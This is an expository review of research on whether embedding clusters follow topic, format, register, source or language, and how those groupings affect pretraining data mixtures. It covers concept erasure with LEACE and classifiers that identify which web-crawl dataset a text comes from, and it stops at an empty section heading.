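Errors in the labels are unlikely to account for the gap, because the two classifiers imitated Llama about equally well. A bigger problem is that the instructions define "format" by a page's style, purpose and origin together. Some categories, such as tutorials, academic writing and transcripts of speech, are close to registers. Others depend on who published the page. A "knowledge article" must come from a moderated platform or reputable source, but an organisation's page about itself may read just like one. "Truncated" covers pages cut off by a paywall or login. Without the web address, the classifier's accuracy fell by 2.9 points for format and 1.4 for topic, so part of the format label depends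 on information outside the text.

An embedding could therefore strongly reflect formality or sentence length and still score low against these 24 formats. The low NMI is good evidence that the clusters do not reflect most differences between formats such as blogs and product pages, but weaker evidence that they do not reflect register in the linguist's sense.

The labels also reflect one way of dividing the web, and Wettig and colleagues say that many other taxonomies would be valid. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, Xu, Sun and colleagues use gradients to study whether models distinguish the same domains as people do.

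### Using the groups to choose training data

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe the mixture of groups in a model's training data as a list of weights $k_1, \dots, k_n$, one per group, which are never negative and add up to 1. If $P_i$ is the distribution of documents in group $i$, the model trains on

$$P_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i P_i$$

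Since the weights cannot change the proportions within a group, clusters that mostly ignore format are a handicap if format matters for training.

Wettig and colleagues tested this with a method adapted from *RegMix* by Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025). For each way of grouping the pages, they trained 512 models with 50 million parameters each on different random mixtures. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmarks MMLU, which tests knowledge with exam-style questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Then they fitted a regression that predicts the loss from each group's share of the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each selected mixture.

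To combine topic and format, they did not search all 576 pairs. They multiplied the weights that the two separate searches had found:

$$\tilde{P}(\text{topic}, \text{format}) = \tilde{P}(\text{topic}) \times \tilde{P}(\text{format})$$

The first three score columns in the table show average accuracy (%) on nine tasks and differ in which benchmark the mixture was meant to improve. The last column shows a separate score, based on 22 tasks, for mixtures meant to improve both benchmarks.

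| Groups reweighted | Aimed at MMLU | Aimed at HellaSwag | Aimed at both | 22-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 26.1 |
| Clusters | 52.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 26.9 |
| Topics | 52.1 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 28.5 |
| Formats | 52.2 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 27.1 |
| Topics and formats | 53.0 | 53.9 | 54.6 | 28.2 |

Used alone, clusters, topics and formats gave similar results. When the target was both benchmarks, they scored within half a point of one another on the nine tasks, and their ranking changed with the target. Wettig and colleagues report one score per mixture, without repeated runs, and warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise. The clusters were clearly useful even though they have no names and hardly reflect format.

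Combining topic and format labels did better than the clusters for all three targets, by 1.0 to 1.4 points on the nine tasks, and also scored higher on the 22 tasks each time. Its advantage over topic or format alone is less certain, because for each target one of the two alone scored slightly higher on the 22 tasks. Wettig and colleagues give the 22-task score less weight because models of this size perform close to chance on some of those tasks.

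These results suggest that the clusters lack something useful, though it may not be format. The combination of topics and formats also had two sets of 24 weights to adjust, while the clusters had one, and it relied on twice as many small models. Combining clusters with formats, or using two unrelated sets of clusters, would have shown whether the gain came from format or from finer control.

Quality filters provide separate evidence that format matters. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores pages for educational value, and training on its highest-scoring pages raised average accuracy from 51.6 to 54.2. Wettig and colleagues measured the proportions of topics and formats among those pages, then drew pages at random in the same proportions. Matching only the topics recovered 29% of the gain, matching only the formats recovered 33%, and matching both recovered 84%. For a second filter, DCLM-fasttext,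 matching both recovered only 35%, so that filter must also select for something else among pages with the same topic and format.

### Earlier clusters based on word frequencies

Researchers were using clusters in training before WebOrganizer. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, split a corpus into clusters and trained a separate copy of a language model, called an expert, on each one. When the system reads new text, it predicts the next token by averaging the experts' predictions. Each expert's weight depends on the distance between the text's vector $h_x$ and the centre $h_{c_j}$ of that expert's cluster:

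$$p(j \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert h_x - h_{c_j} \rVert^2 / T\right)$$

A lower value of $T$ concentrates the weight on the nearest clusters.

Gururangan and colleagues made their vectors with tf-idf rather than a language model. Tf-idf counts the words in a document and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. The researchers first removed very common words and replaced all numbers with a single placeholder, which discards much of what linguists use to recognise register, such as function words. They acknowledge that tf-idf assumes domains differ in vocabulary.

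Most of the resulting clusters look like topics. Among 32 clusters of C4, a cleaned web crawl, one had the leading words "music", "album" and "band", and another had "patients", "treatment" and "body". But a few look more like kinds of text. One had "just", "like", "don" and "know", which suggests informal writing, and another had "site", "page" and "website". The experts trained on informal clusters also predicted text from many other clusters fairly well, whereas the website expert did poorly on all the others. Informal language occurs with many subjects, which may be why those experts transferred better.

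A second corpus, S2ORC, consists entirely of academic papers, so register varies much less. Its 32 clusters only partly matched the papers' fields of study. In political science and environmental science, most of each field's papers fell into a single cluster, while physics and computer science papers were spread over several. The clusters may still follow topic, but more finely than the field labels do. There were more clusters than the 20 fields, and one physics cluster had the leading words "stars" and "galaxies" while another had "quark" and "higgs".

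The clusters helped the models predict text. Experts trained on random groups of documents did worse than a single model, so the gain required grouping documents that had something in common. Gururangan and colleagues also compared clusters with source labels, using eight datasets from the Pile, including Wikipedia, Reddit comments and books from Project Gutenberg. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 8.5 for a single model, 8.4 for experts trained on the eight sources and 8.3 for experts trained on eight clusters. The differences are small, but the clusters were at least as useful as the source labels.

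### Clusters compared with task and source labels

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed R&B ("Regroup and Balance"), which replaces a dataset's original categories with k-means clusters of embeddings and then adjusts the clusters' weights during training. One of their datasets, Dolly-15k, consists of 15,000 instructions in eight task types, such as summarisation, brainstorming and classification. These types describe a text's purpose, so they are closer to register than to topic.

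The seven new clusters mostly followed subject matter instead. Music, sport and entertainment had separate clusters, although one cluster still consisted mainly of summarisation and information extraction tasks on various subjects. Ge and colleagues suggest that language models may organise information more by content than by task type. But the clusters came from ModernBERT-embed, a model built to produce embeddings, so they may reflect its training, as with gte.

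When a small model trained on equal amounts of data from each group, regrouping lowered its final loss on Dolly-15k from 2.788 to 2.761. On Super-NaturalInstructions, a larger collection of instructions, the loss fell from 2.591 to 2.454. But with Skill-It, an existing method for adjusting the weights, regrouping raised the loss on Super-NaturalInstructions from 2.632 to 2.812.

A comparison with source labels used S1-59K, a set of worked solutions to difficult problems. Ten clusters gave a loss of 0.7449, compared with 0.7517 for the original sources. The paper gives the number of sources as 54 in one place and 6 in another. In all these comparisons, giving each group an equal share changes how much the model trains on particular documents. A lower loss therefore shows that the new proportions suited the test data better, which does not necessarily mean that the clusters divide the text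 more naturally. Ge and colleagues found that the loss depended on the number of clusters, which they could tune, while the number of original categories was fixed.

*Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (Peng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *Topic Over Source*, compares topic and source more directly. The team used SlimPajama, a corpus of 591 million documents from seven sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia and two large web collections. They embedded the documents with the BGE embedding model and used k-means to form 10,000 clusters and then 300 larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the 300 clusters and merged them into 12 topics.

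The researchers asked for topics, so names of this kind are not evidence that the clusters follow topic. *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data, also instructs the labelling model to ignore formatting and markup, so a cluster of forum posts about cars would be named after the cars. Peng and colleagues checked their labels on individual documents. The assigned topic was GPT-4o's first choice for 57% of documents and among its first three for 81%, so the 12 topics only roughly describe what each document is about.

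The two web collections covered most of the topics. Documents from GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, however, were mostly about technology, so topic and source are still confounded for those two sources.

Peng and colleagues then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, setting the proportions of the training data either by source or by topic. They chose the proportions with RegMix and with temperature sampling, a simpler rule that bases them on the groups' sizes but makes them more even. The scores are average accuracy in per cent on nine tasks.

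| Method | Weights by source | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 43.89 | 44.39 |
| Temperature sampling | 43.81 | 44.67 |

Without any reweighting, the score was 43.49. Topics did better than sources with both methods, by 0.50 and 0.86 points. Peng and colleagues attribute this to finer control, since a source such as C4 contains both useful and less useful topics. But finer control could help even if topic isn't the best way to divide text. Twelve groups that split up the large web collections could have an advantage over seven sources whatever the groups had in common, and the study didn't test groups based on format.

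The highest score, 45.23, came from giving extra weight to science, relationships and health, the three topics that had raised accuracy most in an earlier experiment on the same nine tasks. Peng and colleagues did not select the most helpful sources in the same way, so this result is weak evidence about whether topic is a better basis than source.

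## Texts on one subject drawn from different sources

When several sources cover the same subjects, it is possible to tell whether a cluster follows source or topic. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested embedding models on such collections in *The Medium Is Not the Message*. In their opening example, they combined summaries of US congressional bills with senators' tweets and sorted the embeddings into 25 clusters with k-means. Some clusters contained mostly bill summaries and others mostly tweets, although both covered subjects such as immigration.

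### Policy texts and court cases

To measure the effect, Fan and colleagues took texts from the Comparative Agendas Project, which labels political documents using a shared list of policy topics, such as education. They used about 1,300 bill summaries, 600 executive orders and 1,300 newspaper articles, in 21 topics. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this collection with at most 64 documents per topic from each source, so its bills and newspaper articles have almost the same spread of topics.

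The design separates topic from source, but not source from register. Bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles are written in different registers, so a cluster of bill summaries could reflect their register as easily as the collection they came from.

Other collections contain matched texts. LexisNexis, Oyez and Wikipedia all publish summaries of the same US Supreme Court cases, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's leading decisions have summaries in German, French and Italian. A third collection pairs English news articles with Spanish, German or Chinese articles about the same event. Here Fan and colleagues used search instead of clustering, taking one text of a pair and checking whether its counterpart was the nearest text in the pooled collection. Recall at rank 1 is the share of searches in which the counterpart was the nearest text.

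They treated language like source, since both divide the texts without changing their subject. They tested ten embedding models with 23 million to 560 million parameters, including MiniLM, a small English model, and three sizes of the multilingual model E5.

### How source enters the similarity of two texts

Fan and colleagues describe an embedding as a sum of separate contributions:

$$x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + \varepsilon$$

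Here $z$ is the content, $c$ is the recorded source or language, $u$ represents unrecorded influences, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each matrix $B$ maps one of these properties to a position in the embedding space.

The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their embeddings. Leaving out $u$ and the noise, and writing $\Gamma_{jk}$ for $B_j^\top B_k$, it expands to

$$x_0^\top x_1 = z_0^\top \Gamma_{zz} z_1 + c_0^\top \Gamma_{cc} c_1 + z_0^\top \Gamma_{zc} c_1 + c_0^\top \Gamma_{cz} z_1$$

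Only $z_0^\top \Gamma_{zz} z_1$ measures how similar the contents are. The term $c_0^\top \Gamma_{cc} c_1$ raises the similarity of any two texts from the same source, whatever they are about. The two mixed terms matter if source and content use overlapping directions, because a certain source then shifts a text's vector in the same way as a certain subject. If the source term is large, k-means will group the texts by source even when the embeddings contain detailed information about topic.

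### How LEACE removes the source

Fan and colleagues used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to remove the source term. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *LEACE* to delete a labelled property from a set of vectors. They proved that a linear classifier can't predict the property better than a constant guess if, and only if, the vectors of every class have the same average. "Better" here means a lower value of a convex loss, such as the loss that logistic regression minimises. The averages are equal exactly when the covariance between the vectors and the labels is zero.

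Many transformations would make the averages equal, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, C) = 0$$

This version assumes that the vectors average zero. In general, with average $\mu$, the solution is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XC})(W\Sigma_{XC})^{+}\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

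where $\Sigma_{XC}$ is the covariance between vectors and source labels, and a raised plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. LEACE finds the part of the rescaled vector that covaries with source, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With two sources it removes a single dimension, and with three sources it removes at most two.

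A small example, adapted from one by Belrose and colleagues, shows the effect. Suppose websites A and B publish equally many texts on medicine and on law. Each text has a vector of two numbers. The first is 1 for medicine and −1 for law. The second is the first plus 3 for texts from website A, and the first minus 3 for texts from website B.

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, website A | (1, 4) | (1, 1) |
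| Medicine, website B | (1, −2) | (1, 1) |
| Law, website A | (−1, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Law, website B | (−1, −4) | (−1, −1) |

Before erasure, two medical texts from different websites are 6 units apart, while a medical and a legal text from the same website are 2.8 apart. K-means with two clusters would group the texts by website, because each text would then lie at a squared distance of 2 from its cluster's centre, compared with 9 if the texts were grouped by topic.

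The vectors from the two websites average (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the source affects only the second number. Setting that number to zero would remove both the source and topic information it contains. LEACE keeps the topic part, which it can recover from the first number, so the vectors then differ only by topic. The average squared change is 9 with LEACE, compared with 10 for setting the number to zero.

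### Clusters and searches before and after erasure

Fan and colleagues sorted the policy texts into 21 clusters, to match the number of topics, and compared the clusters with the topic labels using purity and the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The table shows results for four of the ten models on bills and news.

| Model | Purity before | Purity after | ARI before | ARI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.346 | 0.507 | 0.148 | 0.268 |
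| GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 | 0.171 | 0.328 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.324 | 0.463 | 0.122 | 0.250 |
| E5-large | 0.224 | 0.373 | 0.066 | 0.170 |

Topic purity rose for all ten models and every combination of sources, though sometimes only slightly. With E5-small on executive orders and news, for instance, it rose from 0.289 to 0.290.

Before erasure, MiniLM's clusters probably followed topic within each source, even though their topic purity was only 0.346. That is well above the floor of about 0.05, and the maximum is also low if every cluster contains texts from only one source. Two sources and 21 topics make 42 groups of about equal size, so 21 such clusters could match at most half of the groups, and topic purity could not exceed about 0.51. Erasure allows bills and news articles on the same topic to share a cluster, which frees clusters for other topics. Fan and colleagues also saw improvements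 with other numbers of clusters.

Some of the improvements in search were much larger. The next table gives recall at rank 1.

| Matched texts | E5-large before | E5-large after | MiniLM before | MiniLM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | 0.175 | 0.826 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Swiss cases, German and French | 0.300 | 0.852 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | 0.831 | 0.983 | 0.040 | 0.260 |
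| News, English and other languages | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.150 | 0.277 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.209 | 0.381 | 0.231 | 0.313 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.636 | 0.791 | 0.651 | 0.693 |
| US cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | 0.489 | 0.792 | 0.623 | 0.747 |

With E5-large, the score for searches between German and Italian rose from about 0.18 to 0.83. The model already placed matching cases in corresponding positions within each language, but a shift between the languages kept them apart. Searches between French and Italian worked well from the start, presumably because they are closely related languages and the shift between them is smaller.

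MiniLM improved much less on the German texts. Removing the average difference between two languages can't help much if the model doesn't represent their content in the same way. E5-large still found only 38% of the counterparts between LexisNexis and Wikipedia after erasure, so those summaries must differ by more than a constant shift. Fan and colleagues observe that the hardest summaries to match are short statements of a ruling with few facts about the case.

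To see when erasure works best, they measured how much of the variation in each collection lay along its first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. In the German and French summaries, this direction separated the languages almost completely. Across the collections of matched texts, its share of the variation correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in recall, so erasure tended to help most where one property, probably source or language, dominated the distances between texts.

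Fan and colleagues fitted the eraser to the same pooled texts they searched, which could have exaggerated the gains. Kiepura and colleagues fitted it to one part of each collection and tested it on the rest. For E5-small on the three policy sources, topic purity rose from 0.242 to 0.352, close to the earlier rise from 0.237 to 0.356. The improvement therefore extends to new texts from the same sources.

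The method needs a label for every text and enough texts per label. Fan and colleagues tried to erase information about the outlet from pairs of English news articles, but search didn't improve. The articles came from dozens of outlets, many of which had supplied only a handful.

### Contrastive training as a possible cause

Like gte, the model behind the web-page clusters, the models in these experiments learned to produce embeddings by contrastive training. In each training step the model receives a batch of pairs and must pick out the partner of each text from the other texts in the batch. For a text with vector $q$, a partner $d^{+}$ and candidates $d_j$, a standard loss is

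$$-\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot d^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot d_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant.

If a batch mixes sources, a model learning to match paired texts can eliminate most of the wrong candidates by recognising the source. The partner of a forum post, for example, is likely to come from the same forum. For *Nomic Embed*, Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) therefore filled each batch of 16,384 pairs from a single source. The practice is common, and *Arctic-Embed* (2024) reports that it greatly improved the quality of a family of search models.

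Fan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on single-source batches never has to place different sources in the same region, because it compares texts only within one source. In the formula, adding the same vector $b$ to every candidate in a batch adds $q \cdot b/\tau$ to every exponent, which multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor and leaves the loss unchanged. Apart from the effect of rescaling vectors to a fixed length, which many embedding models do, training on these batches therefore does nothing to remove a shift that already affects a whole source.

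This explains how source clusters could survive contrastive training better than it explains where they come from. Batches that mix sources would reward the model for recognising them, so they might produce even stronger source clusters, but Fan and colleagues did not train models with both kinds of batch to compare them. BERT and GPT-2 also grouped sentences by corpus without any contrastive training, although topic could account for part of that result. Fan and colleagues propose a similar cause for language clusters, since even models trained on translations are also trained on many pairs in which both texts are in the same language.

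### Clusters in place of source labels

Kiepura and colleagues tested whether erasure could work without the source labels or the number of sources. They ran k-means on the embeddings and gave LEACE each text's cluster in place of its source label. They chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when texts lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

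This also tests what the clusters correspond to. If they match the true sources exactly, LEACE produces the same transformation as it would from the true source labels. If they follow topic instead, LEACE removes information about topic and leaves most information about source intact.

The table gives the results for E5-small. Kiepura and colleagues trained linear probes on the transformed vectors to measure how much information about source or language remained. They report each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random text from a given source above a random text from elsewhere. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The task score is topic purity for the policy texts and recall within the first ten results for the others.

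| Collection | AUC, no erasure | AUC, clusters | AUC, true labels | Task score, no erasure | Task score, clusters | Task score, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court cases, 3 languages | 0.999 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.492 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Swiss federal laws, 3 languages | 1.000 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.784 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| US Supreme Court cases, 3 publishers | 0.999 | 0.699 | 0.615 | 0.626 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
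| Policy texts, 3 sources | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.320 | 0.352 |
| News events, 4 languages | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.649 | 0.597 | 0.814 | 0.877 |

In both Swiss collections, the clusters did exactly as well as the true labels, so E5-small's main clusters were the three languages. On the Supreme Court, policy and news texts, the clusters removed less information about source or language than the true labels did. For bills and tweets, the pair in Fan and colleagues' opening example, the results nearly matched, with an AUC of 0.612 for clusters and 0.609 for true labels.

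Other models gave different results. Kiepura and colleagues compared each model's clusters directly with the true labels. The next table shows the range of ARI for the three E5 models and for the other seven.

| Texts and label | E5 models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss court cases, German or French | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Swiss federal laws, 3 languages | 0.55–1.00 | 0.00–1.00 |
| News events, 4 languages | 0.76–0.78 | 0.01–0.55 |
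| Policy texts, 3 sources | 0.60–0.68 | 0.59–0.68 |
| US cases, Oyez or LexisNexis | 0.64–0.88 | 0.00–0.01 |

Some of the intermediate scores probably come from clusters that combine whole groups. If two of three equally common languages share a cluster and the third has its own, the ARI is 0.57. E5-base scored 0.57 on the Swiss laws and E5-large scored 0.55. The policy texts would score about 0.70 if they split cleanly into two clusters, with the executive orders grouped with either the bills or the news articles. The observed scores of 0.59 to 0.68 fit such a split with a few errors.

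In most models, texts clustered mainly by language, but not always. Nomic-v2 separated German from French court cases almost perfectly, yet its clusters of Swiss laws matched language no better than chance (ARI 0.00).

The two English collections give some evidence on whether source or register matters more. In the policy texts, register also varies with source, and all ten models' clusters partly followed these differences. Oyez and LexisNexis cover the same court, and Fan and colleagues say both publish technical summaries of the original opinions, so their texts differ less in register. On these texts, seven of the ten models formed clusters unrelated to the publisher.

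Those models may still contain information about the publisher. For MiniLM, a linear probe could tell the three publishers of court summaries apart with an AUC of 0.986, which is another case of a probe detecting a property that the clusters don't follow. For most of these models, a difference in publisher alone doesn't seem to be enough to determine the main clusters, while a difference in register or language often is. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two collections differ in other ways, and E5's clusters clearly did follow the publisher.

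### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even with the true labels, erasure did not remove all information about source. For the Swiss court cases, the AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.999 to 0.577, but a small neural network trained on the same vectors scored 0.923. For the Supreme Court summaries from three publishers, the linear probe scored 0.615 and the network 0.880.

The linear scores exceed 0.5 partly because LEACE's guarantee holds only for the texts used to fit it. The network scores much higher because LEACE makes the sources' averages equal, but their vectors can still differ in spread and shape. If German texts lay close to the shared average and French texts lay further away in all directions, no linear probe could separate them, but a network could learn to do so from their distance to the average.

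The remaining language information apparently has little effect on clusters and searches. On the Swiss court cases, recall within the first ten results rose from 0.492 to 0.969, even though the network could still identify the language most of the time. Kiepura and colleagues also tried a broader method that removed 32 directions. This reduced the network's AUC further, from 0.923 to 0.838, but recall was lower, at 0.916. The distances between texts seem to depend mainly on the average shift between languages, which LEACE removes, and erasing more directions also removes some content.

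Other methods are designed to erase the nonlinear information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from embeddings of short biographies and then tried to recover it with three kinds of nonlinear classifier. The classifiers' accuracy was between 54.3% and 56.8%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They could still identify a person's profession about three-quarters of the time.

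### Erasure when source and topic are correlated

Fan and colleagues' model assumes that content and source are uncorrelated, which is nearly true of their collections. In most training corpora the two are correlated, as they would be in the earlier example if website A published 40 medical and 10 legal texts and website B the reverse.

| Text | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, website A | 40 | (1, 4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
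| Medicine, website B | 10 | (1, −2) | (1.6, 1.6) |
| Law, website A | 10 | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, −1.6) |
| Law, website B | 40 | (−1, −4) | (−0.4, −0.4) |

Website A's average is now (0.6, 3.6), because most of its texts are medical. To make the averages equal, LEACE subtracts this vector from website A's texts and adds it to website B's, which removes part of the topic along with the source. Afterwards a medical text from website A is closer to website B's legal texts than to its medical texts, so a search for related texts would return the wrong topic first. K-means with two clusters would still separate medicine from law in this example, but noise would cause errors much more easily. If website A published only medicine and website B only law, erasing the source would remove the topic completely.

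The source also remains visible within each topic, since medical texts from the two websites have different vectors. A cut-off at 0 assigns 80 of the 100 texts to the right website, because it separates the topics and most texts on each topic come from one website. This is consistent with the proof about linear classifiers, which concerns convex losses. Logistic regression uses such a loss, and if fitted to these vectors it would give every text the same probability of coming from website A.

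He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If an eraser made the two websites' averages equal within medicine and within law, website A's overall average would be 80% the medical average and 20% the legal one, and website B's would be the reverse. The overall averages could be equal only if the medical and legal averages were the same, which would leave no linear information about topic. An eraser that keeps this information can therefore equalise the sources overall or within each topic, but not both.

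He and colleagues tested this on images, where the same algebra applies. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. After LEACE erased information about the tube, classifiers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the accuracy LEACE had lost in predicting the diagnosis. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method that removes the unwanted property while keeping the covariance between the vectors and a second label. In tests on text, this method tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier ones when the two labels were strongly correlated.

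Both methods need topic labels as well as source labels. Researchers can therefore use them to find out what existing clusters correspond to, but not when they are clustering texts to discover their topics.

Ordinary erasure of one attribute can leave a related attribute mostly intact when the two are moderately correlated. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies, where gender and profession are related, and the accuracy of predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In a corpus such as the Pile, where some sources are almost entirely about one subject, erasing the source would remove much more of the information about topic.

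## Telling apart datasets filtered from the same web crawl

Datasets filtered from a general web crawl are nearly the opposite of the Pile. They have different names and builders, but each covers most of the subjects and kinds of text on the web, so topic and register vary much less from one to the next. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024; revised version published at NeurIPS 2025), Mansour and Heckel tested how well a neural network can identify which of seven open datasets, all taken from Common Crawl, a single text came from. They call the traits that identify a dataset its fingerprint.

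All seven datasets were made by extracting text from web pages, discarding unsuitable pages by simple rules and removing duplicates. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had little other processing. The filtering for DolmaCC and RedPajama-V2 also favoured pages that resemble Wikipedia, while DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu were filtered with classifiers trained to pick out instructive or educational pages. Because all the pages come from the same archive, "source" here mostly means a way of processing pages.

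### Accuracy on single texts

The classifier is a transformer, the usual design for a language model, with 160 million parameters. Mansour and Heckel first trained it to predict the next token in C4. They then replaced its output layer and trained the whole network to identify which dataset a text came from, using 160 million tokens from each dataset. They tested it on 8,192 new texts per dataset.

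| Datasets to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six sources of RedPajama-1T | 98.25% | 16.7% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb | 74.8% | 33.3% |
| C4, DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu | 94.1% | 33.3% |
| All except DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu | 60.7% | 20% |
| C4, FineWeb | 87.4% | 50% |
| C4, DolmaCC | 69.4% | 50% |
| FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu | 78.1% | 50% |
| DCLM-Baseline and any one other | 97.0–99.2% | 50% |

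The near-perfect score is unsurprising because the sources of RedPajama-1T include computer code, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles. The 74.8% for C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb is more informative, because their builders processed the same archive in similar ways. Two machine learning researchers tried to separate C4 from FineWeb by eye. After studying some examples, they sorted 50 new texts from each dataset and averaged 63% accuracy, compared with about 88% for the classifier (87.4% in the detailed results). The differences are hard to notice, but people might still be able to learn them, since the classifier had trained on hundreds of thousands of texts and the researchers had seen far fewer.

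DCLM-Baseline is the easiest dataset to recognise. The program that extracted its text often put blank lines between sentences, which is unrelated to a page's topic or purpose. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so the two share their extraction and formatting, and the 78.1% score for telling them apart almost certainly comes from the subjects and style of educational pages. A perfect score is impossible because FineWeb also contains the pages in FineWeb-Edu. A dataset's name can therefore reflect formatting in one comparison and topic and register in another.

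The date of the crawl seems to matter little. C4 and DolmaCC were the hardest of all 21 pairs to tell apart, even though references to recent events could help a classifier separate them. C4 comes from April 2019, and DolmaCC from crawls between 2020 and 2023.

Classifiers identified the source dataset more accurately from longer texts. When Mansour and Heckel joined several texts from the same dataset into blocks of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb rose to 95.2%, about ten points higher than for single texts of nearly that length. Small differences between datasets add up over many texts. Similarly, in translation models, whole documents matched their corpora better than sentences did. Part of the gain may instead have come from the classifier's training, which also used joined texts.

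### What separates C4 from FineWeb

To find out what the classifier relies on, Mansour and Heckel had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite the texts of C4 and FineWeb under three sets of instructions, each allowing more changes than the last. They then retrained the classifier on each rewritten version.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
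| Rewritten freely, keeping the content and length | 79.5% |
| Rewritten freely, avoiding line breaks and lists | 66.0% |
| Original wording, formatting stripped | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Rewriting every sentence lowered accuracy by only about four points, so the classifier does not depend much on exact wording. Formatting matters more. Stripping line breaks, list markers and extra spaces from the original texts lowered accuracy by 15 points, and telling GPT-4o-mini to avoid such formatting lowered it by 13.5 points compared with free rewriting. Rewriting lowered accuracy by about eight points when the formatting was free to remain and six when it was mostly gone. Changes in accuracy do not add up exactly, and the two ways of removing formatting differ, but removing formatting had the larger effect in both cases.

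Formatting explains only part of the difference. Without it, the classifier was still 22 points above chance, compared with 37 points on the originals. The bag-of-words test, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores order and layout, shows that some of the remaining difference lies in vocabulary. Its 63.5% accuracy probably understates how much vocabulary can reveal, because the test used a simpler classifier. The test also doesn't establish whether the useful words reflect topic or register, since it counts topic words like "football" together with register words like "you".

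Topic at a coarse level explains little of the result. Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini sort samples from each dataset into 13 categories, and the proportions in C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb were similar. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of category $k$ in two datasets, a classifier that knows only a text's category can score at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|\right)$$

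on equal numbers of texts from each. To reach 87.4%, the two sets of shares would have to overlap by only about 25%, which is far from similar. Finer differences of topic could still contribute. The categories also mix topic with register, since advertising appears in the same list as science.

None of the tests controlled for length. The average C4 text has 477 tokens and the average FineWeb text has 700. Even after the third kind of rewriting, the averages were 371 and 489, so some of the remaining 66% accuracy may come simply from differences in length.

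### Recognising a dataset and clustering by it

Mansour and Heckel trained their classifier on texts labeled by dataset and updated all its weights. Its success shows that a text contains evidence of its dataset, but not that a language model groups texts by dataset without being trained to. Probing has the same limitation as evidence of clustering, but the limitation is greater here because a probe usually leaves the language model's weights fixed.

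One of their checks suggests that next-token prediction did not teach their model to separate C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. They froze the network after that training and trained only a new linear output layer to tell the three datasets apart. Its accuracy was 33.2%, no better than guessing. If the network's vectors had formed clusters that matched the datasets, a linear classifier would have done better, so k-means would probably not have recovered the datasets from those vectors. Linear erasure of the source would have removed almost nothing from them.

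A score exactly at chance is a little suspicious, though. Word counts alone can partly separate C4 from FineWeb, and hidden states normally preserve some information about vocabulary, so the output layer may have trained badly. The check also covers only one small model.

A network trained from random weights reached 71.6% accuracy on the three datasets, about three points less than one that started as a pretrained language model. Most of the classifier's ability to tell the datasets apart therefore came from the labelled examples. Increasing the network from 25 million to 410 million parameters changed the accuracy by about half a point.

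### Fingerprints in generated text

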